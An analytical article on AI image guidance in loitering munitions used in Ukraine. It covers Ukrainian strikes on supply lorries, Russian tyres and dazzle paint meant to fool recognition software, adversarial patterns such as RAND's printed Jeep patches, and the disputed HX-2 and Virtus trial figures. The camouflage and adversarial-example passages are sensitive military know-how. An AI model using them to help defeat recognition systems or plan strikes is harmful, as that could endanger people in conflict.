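| Better link, image guidance | 80 | 75% | 60 |

If the force also launches ten times as many drones, hits rise thirtyfold, from 20 to 600, and guidance accounts for a factor of only 1.5 in that rise. In practice the gains would overlap, because a better link also lets the pilot see the target for longer.

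No public data separate these effects in the real campaign. According to The Insider, Tochnyi counts at least 14 types of drone used for middle strikes. The Hornet has image guidance, and Euromaidan Press' *Just reaching the front line has become very risky* (2026) says that the Bulava also has AI targeting, but pilots may have flown the drones by hand to the end in many of the 130 strikes. To isolate the effect of guidance, Ukraine would have to send the same drones against the same roads, with image guidance on for some flights and off for others, and record every launch.

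The tactics also predate these drones. The Institute for the Study of War credits Russia's Rubikon drone centre with pioneering attacks on moving Ukrainian logistics well behind the front from early 2025. Guidance probably still mattered in Ukraine's campaign, because many attacks end close to the ground, beside vehicles that carry jammers, where a pilot is most likely to lose the video feed.

### Twenty minutes off course in the rain

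Clear roads help only if the drone's camera can see them. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in western Ukraine by Shield AI and the Ukrainian company Iron Belly. A V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that costs about a million dollars, photographed a civilian car from every side and sent the pictures to the D4, a cheap one-way drone. The D4 was to find the car by comparing those pictures with its own camera view.

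Light rain began soon after launch. It blurred the D4's camera and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually corrected its course, reached the car and made several passes over it.

The recovery is evidence in the software's favour, but the D4 had time to recover because it was still on its way. A Hornet at full speed covers its last 500 metres in nine seconds. Water on a lens can also blur hundreds of frames in a row, far too many for a tracker to bridge by prediction. In combat, 20 extra minutes in the air would use energy and give air defences more time to shoot. This was a single flight by a different drone, so it cannot show how often rain defeats a Hornet.

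### Why developers withhold target selection

The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let its deep-strike drones choose targets, because the drones spend so long over Russian cities and civilians. Each extra minute over traffic or houses gives a recogniser more chances to make a mistake. Andriy Chulyk, a co-founder of the guidance firm Sine Engineering, compared the problem with self-driving cars. He said that even Tesla, with its enormous resources, had worked on them for ten years without making a product people could be sure of. A one-way drone is also limited to the computer it can carry. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law thinks full autonomy is already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but sees mass deployment as a different challenge.

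Irina Terekh, the chief executive of the drone maker Fire Point, told UNN that a person should make the final decision. Her company's drones compare the camera view with a map to make a last course correction, much as the Tomahawk does. This can improve accuracy against a fixed target without requiring the software to identify vehicles.

The roads to Crimea show why that judgement is difficult. Dash-cam footage described by the Kyiv Post shows air-defence systems and army lorries driving beside civilian lorries and private cars. The motorists' channel reported that the drones were hitting military vehicles and large goods and fuel lorries, and leaving cars and buses alone. This is useful testimony from the Russian side that the attacks were selective. But correctly recognising a vehicle as a lorry does not establish whose it is or what it carries, and the duty to avoid wrong targets depends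 on both.

Russian officials have since restricted civilian traffic on parts of the route. Some Russian commentators complained that this would make real targets easier to find, and they have a point, because with fewer civilian vehicles on the road, a larger share of the vehicles a drone sees are military. Other Russian measures hinder the drones. Commanders have banned convoys in some areas and sent mobile fire teams to escort others, according to Shevko, and bloggers have called for nets over the roads. A hit rate from May 2026 may therefore not hold a year later.

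### Russia's Molniya drones

Russia had begun putting similar guidance on fixed-wing drones before Ukraine's campaign grew. Kohanets reports in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist, had seen intercepted video of a Molniya strike drone locking on to a target automatically. Beskrestnov said the guidance was mainly meant for hitting distant targets when the radio link disappears near the ground, and that guiding such an aircraft in wind was quite difficult.

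The intercepted video shows that the function exists, but not its hit rate. Russia's drones also lack one of the advantages behind the Ukrainian campaign, because Russian forces lost access to Starlink in February 2026. If a Molniya loses its link before it reaches the road, it cannot use its target lock.

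## Tyres on Russian bombers: decoys, camouflage and images made to deceive

Rain on a lens or unfamiliar winter scenery makes image guidance fail, and an enemy can deliberately cause the same kind of failure by changing what a target looks like. The best-known attempt dates from August 2023, when satellite images of Engels, an air base deep inside Russia, showed car tyres on top of two Tu-95 strategic bombers. Tyres later appeared on other aircraft, including a Su-34 strike jet. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024), citing the Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of the Tu-95s at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle.

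### What is confirmed about the tyres

The pictures prove that the tyres were there, but CNN could not verify why, according to *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires* (Cotovio and Mezzofiore). One analyst interviewed for the article suggested that the tyres might stop fragments from an explosion above the aircraft. A drone maker thought they might mask some of the bombers' heat, but said infrared cameras would still show the aircraft. A NATO official believed they were meant to protect against drones, but didn't know whether they would have any effect.

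The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* argued instead that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles whose seekers compare the target with stored images. The evidence was mostly timing. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles, which have infrared imaging seekers, and Russia had repainted Black Sea Fleet warships at about the time Ukraine began using the missiles.

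In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that if you put tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She was talking about software that helps staff sift through large amounts of imagery, and in the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, she named neither Russia nor any weapon. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) treated her remark as official confirmation of its theory. She probably had the Russian bombers in mind, but her remark doesn't establish why Russia used the tyres or whether they affected any missile.

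This explanation of Russia's purpose is therefore a plausible inference. Nobody appears to have published a test or combat record showing that the tyres ever made a weapon miss, so it is unknown whether they did.

The effect of the tyres would also depend on the weapon. Tyres on a few wings would hardly affect a missile that matches the whole scene below it, as the Tomahawk does, and would not affect a weapon that flies to the coordinates of a parking stand. But they could affect a seeker that has to pick out the bomber itself.

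### Why an enemy changes the reliability figure

A reliability figure treats failures as a matter of chance. An enemy who looks for a weapon's weak points removes much of the chance.

Suppose a recogniser finds lorries 90 percent of the time in each of 19 kinds of paint and covering, but only 10 percent of the time in a twentieth. A test that used all 20 equally would give an average of 86 percent. If the enemy discovers the twentieth and applies it to every lorry, the same software will find only 10 percent of them.

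Sending more drones also helps less than usual, because they all run the same software and a disguise that defeats one will probably defeat the others. Suppose a drone hits ordinary lorries 80 percent of the time and disguised ones 10 percent, and half the lorries are disguised. Four drones sent at one lorry will almost always get at least one hit if it is ordinary, but have only a 34 percent chance if it is disguised, which makes 67 percent overall. If misses were independent, the same average hit rate of 45 percent per drone would give four drones a 91 percent chance.

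Earlier test results still hold for the targets that testers used, but they are little help in predicting how a system will handle a disguise nobody had thought of. The defender may also learn faster than the attacker, because Russian commanders can compare their losses of painted and plain lorries, while Ukrainian crews often lose the video feed before impact.

### Camouflage, decoys and computed patterns

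Camouflage makes a real target harder to find or recognise, so when it fools a recogniser, the usual result is a missed target. A net over a tank makes it harder for both people and software to spot. If the tyres work as The War Zone believes, they are camouflage aimed mainly at software, because a person looking at the picture can still see a bomber with tyres on it.

A decoy is a false target meant to attract an attack. The War Zone reports that Russia has painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels, and that the silhouette of a submarine, with a fake structure on top, has appeared at a naval base. Decoys reduce the share of objects flagged by recognition software that are real targets. If five real missile launchers stand among 15 dummies, and the software flags 90 percent of the real ones and 60 percent of the dummies, only a third of the objects it flags will be real launchers.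 A force that attacked every flagged object would use three weapons for each real launcher it hit.

Better sensors and software make convincing decoys more expensive. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that nobody should expect an inflatable F-35 to pass for a real one. A decoy also has to reproduce the signals a real aircraft gives off and the daily activity around it.

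A computed pattern, which researchers call an adversarial example, exploits the arithmetic of a particular network. The attacker leaves the network's numbers alone and changes the picture to increase the error, which is the reverse of training. No single change has to be large, because the effects add up. If each of 10,000 pixels shifts a raw score by only 0.001, the total shift can reach 10. In the earlier example, where the network gave "missile" a confidence of 91 percent, the raw score for "missile" led the others by just three.

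A pattern computed to fool a network may look meaningless to a person or be barely visible. In one well-known demonstration, researchers made a patterned plastic turtle that a network classified as a rifle. Nothing published suggests that Russia computed the arrangement of its tyres.

### RAND's printed patches on a Jeep

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, examined whether computed patterns could hide something valuable from military surveillance. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues began with a small network that classified everyday pictures correctly 73 percent of the time. They altered the pictures digitally, varying how much the attacker knew.

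| What the attacker knows | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Neither the network's design nor its training pictures | 18% |
| The training pictures | 16% |
| The design | 15% |
| The design and the training pictures | 10% |
| Everything, including the network's trained numbers | 8% |

Secrecy made a difference of only ten percentage points. An attacker who knew almost nothing about the network could train a substitute, compute a pattern against it, and still defeat the original most of the time. RAND sensibly advises the Pentagon to protect its training data and trained networks, but on these figures secrecy alone would not have kept this network safe.

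The attacker in that experiment could alter every pixel, but the owner of a lorry cannot edit the image inside an enemy drone, so RAND ran a physical trial. The team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with dense foliage and open desert while a drone photographer filmed it from up to 400 feet. They computed patches against three object detectors, with complete knowledge of each. In digital tests, the patches cut detection almost to zero.

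Printed patches were much less effective. With the drone at about 100 feet, they could make a detector identify the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, they stopped working because the camera no longer captured the pattern clearly. RAND estimated that patches meant to work at real surveillance distances might have to be as large as football fields, which rules them out for a moving vehicle.

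RAND concluded that computed patterns for hiding objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective. The test involved only one vehicle, a Jeep, at one site several years ago, and one of the detectors often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch. But the attackers had full knowledge of the software, and their patches still failed because of distance.

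One of RAND's supporting calculations is too optimistic. RAND says that even if a patch fooled the software on 99 percent of frames, software processing 30 frames a second would still identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. But frames are not independent, so the correct identifications would probably come in bunches with long gaps between them.

The trial also concerned a camera that stays high above its target, whereas a seeker keeps getting closer, so a pattern that is blurred at 300 metres may be sharp at 30. But a drone with a similar camera flying at 90 kilometres an hour would by then be little more than a second from impact, and its tracker would normally have locked on well before. The pattern would have to break an existing lock, which RAND did not test.

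### Striped lorries on the supply roads

In late May 2026, weeks after Ukraine's campaign against supply lorries began, photographs showed Russian Ural and KAMAZ lorries painted with bold white stripes or a swirling, leaf-like pattern. The paint covers most of the outside of each lorry, including the wheels (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). It resembles the dazzle paint the Royal Navy adopted in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. Russian bloggers said the new version was meant to counter drones such as the Hornet.

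The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas expects the stripes to affect recognition because striped lorries are unlikely to be in the training data (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026)). Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL much the same. He added that developers can't teach the software to accept anything lorry-shaped, because a system trained on military buses must not classify school buses as military ones. Keeping the categories narrow protects civilians but makes the software easier to fool with paint.

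None of this shows the stripes worked. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, calls their effectiveness an open question and quotes a Russian blogger who doubted they would affect modern algorithms.

Newdick suggests that the paint matters more while a drone is searching than during the final attack. That fits how trackers work, since bold stripes may even give the tracker more contrast to follow once an operator has selected a lorry. But if the software fails to flag striped lorries, the operator has to find them by eye, which could be a real handicap when one person is supervising several drones. RFE/RL says the Hornet could allow that arrangement.

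### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

People have defeated recognition software with far less effort. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells a story from *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, was testing a robot meant to detect people approaching a squad. A squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of the robot to provide training data. On the seventh day, any Marine who touched it undetected would win.

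The software detected none of the eight Marines. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The software had learned to recognise people walking, and none of these five looked like a person walking as they approached.

The eight attempts were not independent, since some Marines shared a trick and all of them had spent days with the robot. If they had been independent, the result would show, at 90 percent confidence, an evasion rate of at least 75 percent. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told the story to Scharre, who warned in 2023 that it didn't reflect what the technology could do by then. The story is weak evidence about current detectors, but it does show how differently a test can end once the people in front of the camera are trying to beat it, even when the same people supplied the training data.

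### Fewer than half the targets, and the opposite finding

Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, has given the closest thing to a combat estimate. In March 2026 he told Air Force Times that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets", because they are all camouflaged. He gave no test data, and "capture" could mean finding a target or locking on to one. But he builds such systems, so he had little commercial reason to understate their performance.

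His estimate is compatible with much better results elsewhere. If software finds 90 percent of uncovered vehicles but 30 percent of camouflaged ones, and four-fifths of the vehicles are camouflaged, it will find 42 percent overall. On an open highway, the same software could find nearly all the vehicles there. Matviyuk said that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives, where targets are not camouflaged.

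CSIS, however, lists among its key findings from Ukraine that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. This is plausible because a network can learn small, consistent differences between real vehicles and dummies from thousands of pictures, and it doesn't get tired. Maven once marked a person in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

The finding holds only if developers keep supplying new data from the battlefield as the enemy's methods change. CSIS also lists difficulty in tracking camouflaged targets among the limitations holding the technology back. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because software can expose a familiar kind of net or dummy that a tired operator would overlook, then fail on a new one. CSIS's key findings include no detection rate for either case, so only Matviyuk's account gives planners a figure they could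 use in a calculation, and that figure is rough.

### Infrared and radar checks

Dazzle paint changes how a lorry looks in visible light, but not the heat of its engine. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that it would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on a thermal camera. But some paints reduce a vehicle's heat signature, and Russia could combine the stripes with thermal camouflage.

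A parked bomber is a harder case because its engines may be cold. An infrared camera then has to distinguish the wings from the tarmac by small differences in temperature, and rubber tyres warm and cool at a different rate from metal. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* argues that the tyres were meant to break up the infrared image. If so, an infrared check would rely on the image that the tyres were meant to disrupt.

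Printed patterns do not affect radar, but an enemy can interfere with it in other ways. When Zhang and colleagues simulated small radar reflectors on vehicles, a detector's average precision fell from 57 percent to 32 percent. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought it back to 56 percent. They also note that reflectors make a vehicle more conspicuous, so an operator might send a camera to inspect it.

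Combining sensors forces an enemy to defeat them all, but how the software combines them matters. RAND cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 despite having a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times, and each change erased the record of her movement. A seeker designed that way could lose a disguised lorry even if one of its sensors detected the lorry throughout.

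### Retraining against a moving target

Retraining worked well against the simulated reflectors because RAND already knew about them. In war, developers first have to notice the new disguise, then collect and label pictures of it. Humphreys estimates that a classifier would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint. Moore made the same point about the tyres, saying that if an update takes six months, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day.

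How much of the time the software is current depends on how quickly it is updated after a new disguise appears and how soon the next disguise follows. If the enemy changes its disguise every T days and an update takes R days from the disguise's first appearance, the software is current for a share (T − R) / T of the time, or never if R is at least as long as T.

| Time to update | New disguise every 30 days | Every 90 days | Every year |
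|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 77% | 92% | 98% |
| 30 days | 0% | 67% | 92% |
| 180 days | 0% | 0% | 51% |

These figures assume that every update works and that the enemy repaints all its vehicles at once. Repainting a whole fleet takes time, which helps the developers. RAND estimates that developers need days to weeks to devise a countermeasure and only hours to distribute a software update, but says that how long they take to notice the problem depends partly on luck. The problem is harder to notice with one-way drones, because they bring no pictures back.

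In response, Central Command planned a trial, described by Moore, in which five companies chosen from about 100 applicants would supply image software that its own staff could retrain without engineers. This would save time, but the staff changing the software may not be equipped to test it.

Retraining can create new errors. Marijan warns that software trained too heavily on a pattern may start flagging a similar logo on a civilian vehicle. Newdick suggests training drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. This might work for a while, but Russia could then paint stripes on wrecks to use them as decoys.

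### A human look before the attack

A person can usually see through a disguise aimed at software. Humphreys says a human can easily detect the painted lorries, and a spokesman for Brave1 told RFE/RL that a person always authorises Ukraine's drone strikes. People and networks tend to make different mistakes, so an enemy may need two kinds of disguise to deceive both. Bold stripes make a lorry more obvious to an operator, and the software may have been trained on images of the nets that would hide it from the operator.

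An operator can check the target only with a working radio link and a usable picture. Operators can't tell a distant tank from a good dummy when an FPV camera shows it in only a few pixels, and they can't see it once jamming has cut the link. Decoys can also use up operators' time, and RAND notes that enough false alarms may lead them to ignore the software altogether.

Even with a good picture, how much an operator helps depends on what they are asked to look at. Someone who only approves or rejects the software's flags can reject a decoy or a school bus. To protect civilians, Matviyuk's company leaves the final command to an operator. But an operator can only find a lorry that the software missed by also searching the rest of the picture.

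## The HX-2 and Virtus trials: why test results and combat results differ

The HX-2 and the Virtus are Germany's two new loitering munitions. Onboard software helps to find and follow the target, and an operator approves each strike. Their reported results range from no hits in four attempts to 17 hits in 17. Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021, makes the HX-2, a 12-kilogram electric drone that takes off from a catapult. Stark, a Berlin company founded in 2024, makes the Virtus, which is heavier and takes off vertically. Both makers claim a range of at least 100 kilometres.

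### Where each figure comes from

People who had watched the Virtus trials in October 2025 told the Financial Times about the four misses, according to DroneXL (2025). Resilience Media's *At Haraka Storm, failure is a ‘feature, not a bug’ for Stark* reports that Stark took four drones to Haraka Storm, a British Army exercise in Kenya, and launched two, which both missed by a wide margin. The other two misses were in Germany, where one drone veered off course and came down in a wood, according to The Jerusalem Post.

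Stark replied that the trials were experimental and that it had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya (Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*). Both accounts can be true, since the Virtus can land again and a successful mission need not include an attack.

The HX-2 reportedly hit with all 17 launches that October, in a secret comparison at the Munster training area in Germany. *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, by Kohanets and Frolova, takes this from the Ukrainian outlet Defence Express, which was summarising leaks in the German and international press. The article adds that the Virtus missed twice at Munster, presumably the two German misses already counted. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, would not comment on the leaks. IMI (2026), a German anti-militarist group, quotes the Süddeutsche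 Zeitung as reporting that the drones carried no live warheads. The newspaper also noted that the tabloid Bild's account of the tests was very favourable to Helsing, and that a former Bild editor-in-chief now runs Helsing's communications. The 17 hits may still be accurate, but this connection is a reason to want the Bundeswehr's own record.

In December, General Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, put the "probability of destroying targets" above 90 percent for both weapons. Kohanets and Frolova don't report how many launches this figure is based on. Breuer probably meant hitting targets, not destroying them, because Volksstimme's *Deutsche Drohnenwaffe ist komplett* describes a Virtus warhead test on a blasting ground at about that time as the first live shot in Germany.

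The combat figure comes from a Ukrainian document received by the German defence ministry, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*, a summary of the German newspaper's reporting. POLITICO also saw the ministry's information. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a repost of the POLITICO article, says the HX-2 "reached its target" in five of 14 missions, while Militarnyi says it hit the target in five. If POLITICO used "reached" to mean something less than "hit", there may have been fewer than five hits.

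Bloomberg had already reported problems on 19 January 2026, after seeing a German ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025. European Pravda's *Media* (2026) summarises the findings as trouble with take-off and missing AI components. Militarnyi adds Bloomberg's claim that only 25 percent of the HX-2s in front-line tests launched. That launch rate can't apply to the 14 missions, because only three or four drones would have launched and five missions succeeded. If the 14 missions were the launches that worked, there were about 56 attempts and the success rate was 9 percent. If the missions and the launch rate came from different series, the figures can't be combined.

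Forsal's *Niemiecki startup pod ścianą. Nowy dron oblał testy w Ukrainie* points out that neither country's defence ministry confirmed the presentation. Helsing denied that the HX-2 often failed at take-off, according to Kyiv Post. Helsing (2026) said that the unit that tested the drone had asked for over 1,000 more, and that the HX-2 had scored at or very near 100 percent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. The company told POLITICO that Ukraine had used only a "low double-digit" number at the front, too few to draw reliable conclusions.

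The latest of the five main figures comes from Project Flytrap, a US Army exercise at Pabradė in Lithuania in spring 2026. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports 15 hits and two near misses in 17 sorties. Axios published the result on 9 June, and Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine* attributes it to the American military. A Helsing representative confirmed the Axios report to Litnarovych, in *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*. This figure has the best source of the five because the US Army, which ran the exercise, was not selling the drone.

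### What such small samples can support

The exact method used for StormBreaker gives these 95 percent intervals.

| Weapon and setting | Result | 95% interval | Who first gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtus, Kenya and Germany, October 2025 | 0 of 4 | 0–60% | Unnamed witnesses |
| HX-2, Munster, October 2025 | 17 of 17 | 80–100% | Leaks to the press |
| Both, German tests, December 2025 | Above 90% | No count | General Breuer |
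| HX-2, Ukraine, 2025 | 5 of 14 | 13–65% | A Ukrainian document |
| HX-2, Lithuania, spring 2026 | 15 of 17 | 64–99% | US Army |

Four straight misses could come from a mediocre weapon as well as a useless one. A drone that hits half the time will miss four times in a row in one series out of 16, but one that hits 90 percent of the time will do so only once in 10,000. The Virtus that flew in October therefore almost certainly did not have the 90 percent hit rate Breuer described two months later, unless a single fault spoiled several of the flights. Either Stark had improved it or the later tests were easier. If Breuer's figure included the two German misses, Stark would have needed at least 19 straight hits to bring the rate above 90 percent.

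The difference between the HX-2's results in Ukraine and Lithuania is unlikely to be due to chance alone, even though the two intervals overlap slightly, between 64 and 65 percent. If the true hit rate had been the same in both places, a gap this wide would appear in fewer than one comparison in 100. For Ukraine and Munster, the chance is about one in 10,000. Helsing is right that 14 missions are too few to determine the HX-2's combat hit rate precisely, but they are enough to show that something was different in Ukraine. Its objection also applies to its own evidence, since 17 launches is not a much larger sample than 14.

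The drones tested may have differed from those used in combat. ECCI says the ministry's documents leave it unclear whether Germany was buying the version that flew in Ukraine. Helsing also had months to fix faults between the Ukrainian missions and the American exercise. But if the leaks are accurate, improvement over time can't explain the Munster result, because the HX-2 scored its 17 hits there in the same year that it struggled at the front.

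Combining the results would hide these differences. Ukraine and Lithuania together make 20 successes in 31 attempts, or 65 percent, which overstates the success rate at the front in 2025 and understates the rate on the range in 2026. Including Munster raises the total to 37 in 48, or 77 percent. If Helsing then scored 100 hits in 100 launches on a test range, the combined rate would rise to 93 percent without any new flights at the front. Adding the four Virtus attempts would make even less sense because they involve a different aircraft.

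The available results are also a biased sample. People leak results that are surprisingly bad or that damage a competitor, and companies publicise good ones.

### Launch, batteries, jamming or vision?

A drone's failure to leave its catapult can't be the fault of its vision software. According to Militarnyi, Bloomberg's sources attributed the launch failures to mechanical faults in the catapult. WELT, quoted by IMI, reports that several Helsing drones crashed immediately after launch, even though company staff had come to the front and prepared them through the night.

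The battery fire in Kenya may have caused a miss, but reports differ on when it started. One of Resilience Media's sources said the battery burst into flames in mid-air. The Jerusalem Post, citing the Financial Times, reported that the drone ignited on impact, in which case it had already missed.

Accounts also differ on the role of jamming. Forsal's *Niemcy chcą kupić drony za ćwierć miliarda. Ukraińcy sprawdzili* notes that Bloomberg blamed Russian interference for cutting the link between drone and operator, while WELT and POLITICO blamed mainly technical faults, including unstable video. Both accounts may describe the same flights, because a crew whose picture breaks up can't always tell whether the cause is jamming or a weak transmitter.

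The Virtus that veered off course in Germany may have had a navigation error or a flight-control fault, or locked on to the wrong object. Operators may have contributed to some failures in Ukraine, partly because of the drone's design. POLITICO mentions "rigid sensor systems", and Militarnyi says rigid control technology forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Both probably refer to a camera fixed to the airframe, which meant the pilot had to turn the whole drone to look sideways.

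Weather is a weaker explanation for the misses in Kenya. Resilience Media describes 35-degree heat and torrential rain, but Helsing says its drone did well at the same exercise. The two companies may have flown on different days.

The closest the reports come to mentioning machine vision is POLITICO's phrase "limits in target acquisition", which could mean that software failed to recognise a vehicle, that the vehicle covered too few pixels, or that the operator couldn't find it. If Bloomberg is right that some AI components were missing, part of the failure may have come from drones having no working target-recognition software, and their misses wouldn't be evidence against target recognition.

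WELT reports mission outcomes for one Ukrainian unit flying Helsing drones, although the passage IMI quotes does not name the model. About 40 percent of missions ended in a hit or near miss. Almost one drone in five crashed at launch or was lost in flight to jamming or technical faults. About 15 percent were shot down or failed because of faulty target tracking. Roughly a quarter of the missions are unexplained. Because the 15 percent combines enemy fire with tracking errors, tracking could account for almost none of it or nearly all of it, and it may also have caused failures among the unexplained missions.

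An invented example shows how little the total reveals.

| Setting | Clean launch | Reaches the target with a working link | Hits from there | Hits per launch attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 98% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Combat, with heavy jamming | 80% | 49% | 92% | 36% |
| Combat, with poor vision | 80% | 92% | 49% | 36% |

In the second row, the guidance works as well as it did on the range, and Helsing should work on the radio link. In the third, the link holds and the software loses about half the targets. Both rows match the success rate reported from Ukraine. For StormBreaker, DOT&E could say that at most three of nine failures involved the seeker. The HX-2 also had nine failures in its 14 missions, but the public record is consistent with vision having caused none of them or most of them. The figures from Ukraine therefore don't establish that the software was at fault,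 and the 15 hits in Lithuania don't rule out software failures in conditions the exercise did not include.

Few range trials include enemy fire, which lowers hit rates in combat. Ukraine's general staff claims to have stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya drones that Russia used in one week, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). If that is accurate, only 9 percent got through, and even if 90 percent of those had hit their targets, about 8 percent of the drones launched would have hit. The HX-2 and the Virtus do the same job as the Lancet, so a Russian defence as effective as Ukraine's would lower their hit rate in the same way.

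### What an informative trial would record

The testers would first have to decide what counts as a hit. WELT's unit counted near misses as successes, and by that rule the HX-2 scored 17 out of 17 in Lithuania. The testers should also fix the number of launches, the version of the drone and its software, and the grounds for declaring a launch void. Otherwise a maker can run several series and publicise the best. A drone that hits 80 percent of the time has a 2 percent chance of 17 straight hits in one series, but a 20 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten series.

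Every attempted launch should count, including those that fail on the catapult. The record should also explain why any drone was left unused. Stark left two of its four drones on the ground in Kenya, and it matters whether they were spares or had faults.

The targets and terrain should be new to the developers. The Bundeswehr's film from December showed an attack on a truck-sized target, and its pictures from November 2026 show a drone flying at a tank in front of an open field. In between, it tried harder conditions at Ohrdruf in April, where its drone network engaged both stationary and moving targets, according to Spartanat (2026). A more informative trial would use vehicles the software has never seen, some of them under nets or trees. It would also include civilian vehicles, so that testers could count wrong hits.

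Tests need active jamming by a team that tries to beat the drone and changes its methods when they fail. The US Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said the HX-2 could find and track targets and fly "even under jamming". The published accounts do not include how many of the 17 flights were jammed or how strong the jamming was. If testers chose at random which flights to jam, they could measure how many hits jamming prevented.

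Soldiers should fly the drones in trials. Defence Blog's *British Army trials new recon-strike drones in Kenya* reports that British soldiers operated the HX-2 there for 18 days without direct support from its developer, Helsing. That is a good trial design, but the account comes from a Helsing employee, and the published figures do not include the number of attacks.

Finally, someone independent of the maker should assign a cause to each failure, and should be free to answer "unknown". That requires a recording of what the camera saw, what the software had locked on to, the state of the radio link and the operator's commands. This is easier to get on a test range than at the front, because a drone without a live warhead can carry a recorder that survives. The US Army may already have some of this data. Army Recognition's *U.S. Soldiers Test Helsing HX-2 AI Strike Drone Achieving 15 Kills*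 (2026) says the Lithuanian exercise, which assessed more than 20 systems, used standardised data collection.

Such a trial would be affordable. The German tender that POLITICO saw covered 4,350 HX-2s with simulators and other equipment for €267.7 million, or about €61,500 per drone. Testers could fly with and without jamming, against open and covered vehicles, on familiar and unfamiliar ground. Twenty launches of each of the eight combinations would use 160 drones worth about €10 million, less than 4 percent of the order. Each combination would give only a rough hit rate, but the testers could compare all 80 jammed flights with all 80 unjammed ones. For 64 hits in 80 flights, the interval would be about 70 to 88 percent.

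### What Germany bought, and the case for buying early

In April 2025, Germany's Bundeswehr announced two contracts for a large number of loitering munitions, which troops would test before its leaders decided on bigger orders, according to Janes. By January 2026, people familiar with the tests had told Bloomberg that the HX-2 and the Virtus had performed well, while Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, had failed to present a working demonstrator (DroneXL (2026)).

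The German parliament's budget committee approved contracts of about €268 million each for Helsing and Stark on 25 February 2026, weeks after the figure of five in 14 became public. The full agreements could be worth up to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark, according to The Jerusalem Post. The committee also approved a purchase from Rheinmetall on 15 April (Janes, 2026).

The commitment so far is smaller than these sums. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that the firm orders cover only munitions for qualification, the formal process of proving that a weapon meets its requirements. Parliament allows the Bundeswehr to buy the rest only after a weapon has qualified. STARK (2026) likewise says its delivery of several thousand drones within two years depends on successful qualification.

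Both weapons have since passed the live-warhead part of qualification, the Virtus in late August and the HX-2 in mid-November, according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026). The tests focused on the final phase of the attack, from approach to detonation. The procurement office did not disclose the number of launches or the success rates (UA.News, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*, 2026), so outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval for either weapon's success rate.

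Some reports from the front are more favourable. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, which draws on the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, says that feedback from Ukrainian soldiers shows the HX-2 is reliable, though they still find occasional defects in propellers and launch mechanisms. Rozouvan (2026), in *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, reported in October that more Ukrainian units wanted the drone. Praise and demand are weaker evidence than a count of launches and hits, and demand also depends on what else a unit can get. Both are still consistent with the HX-2 having improved since 2025.

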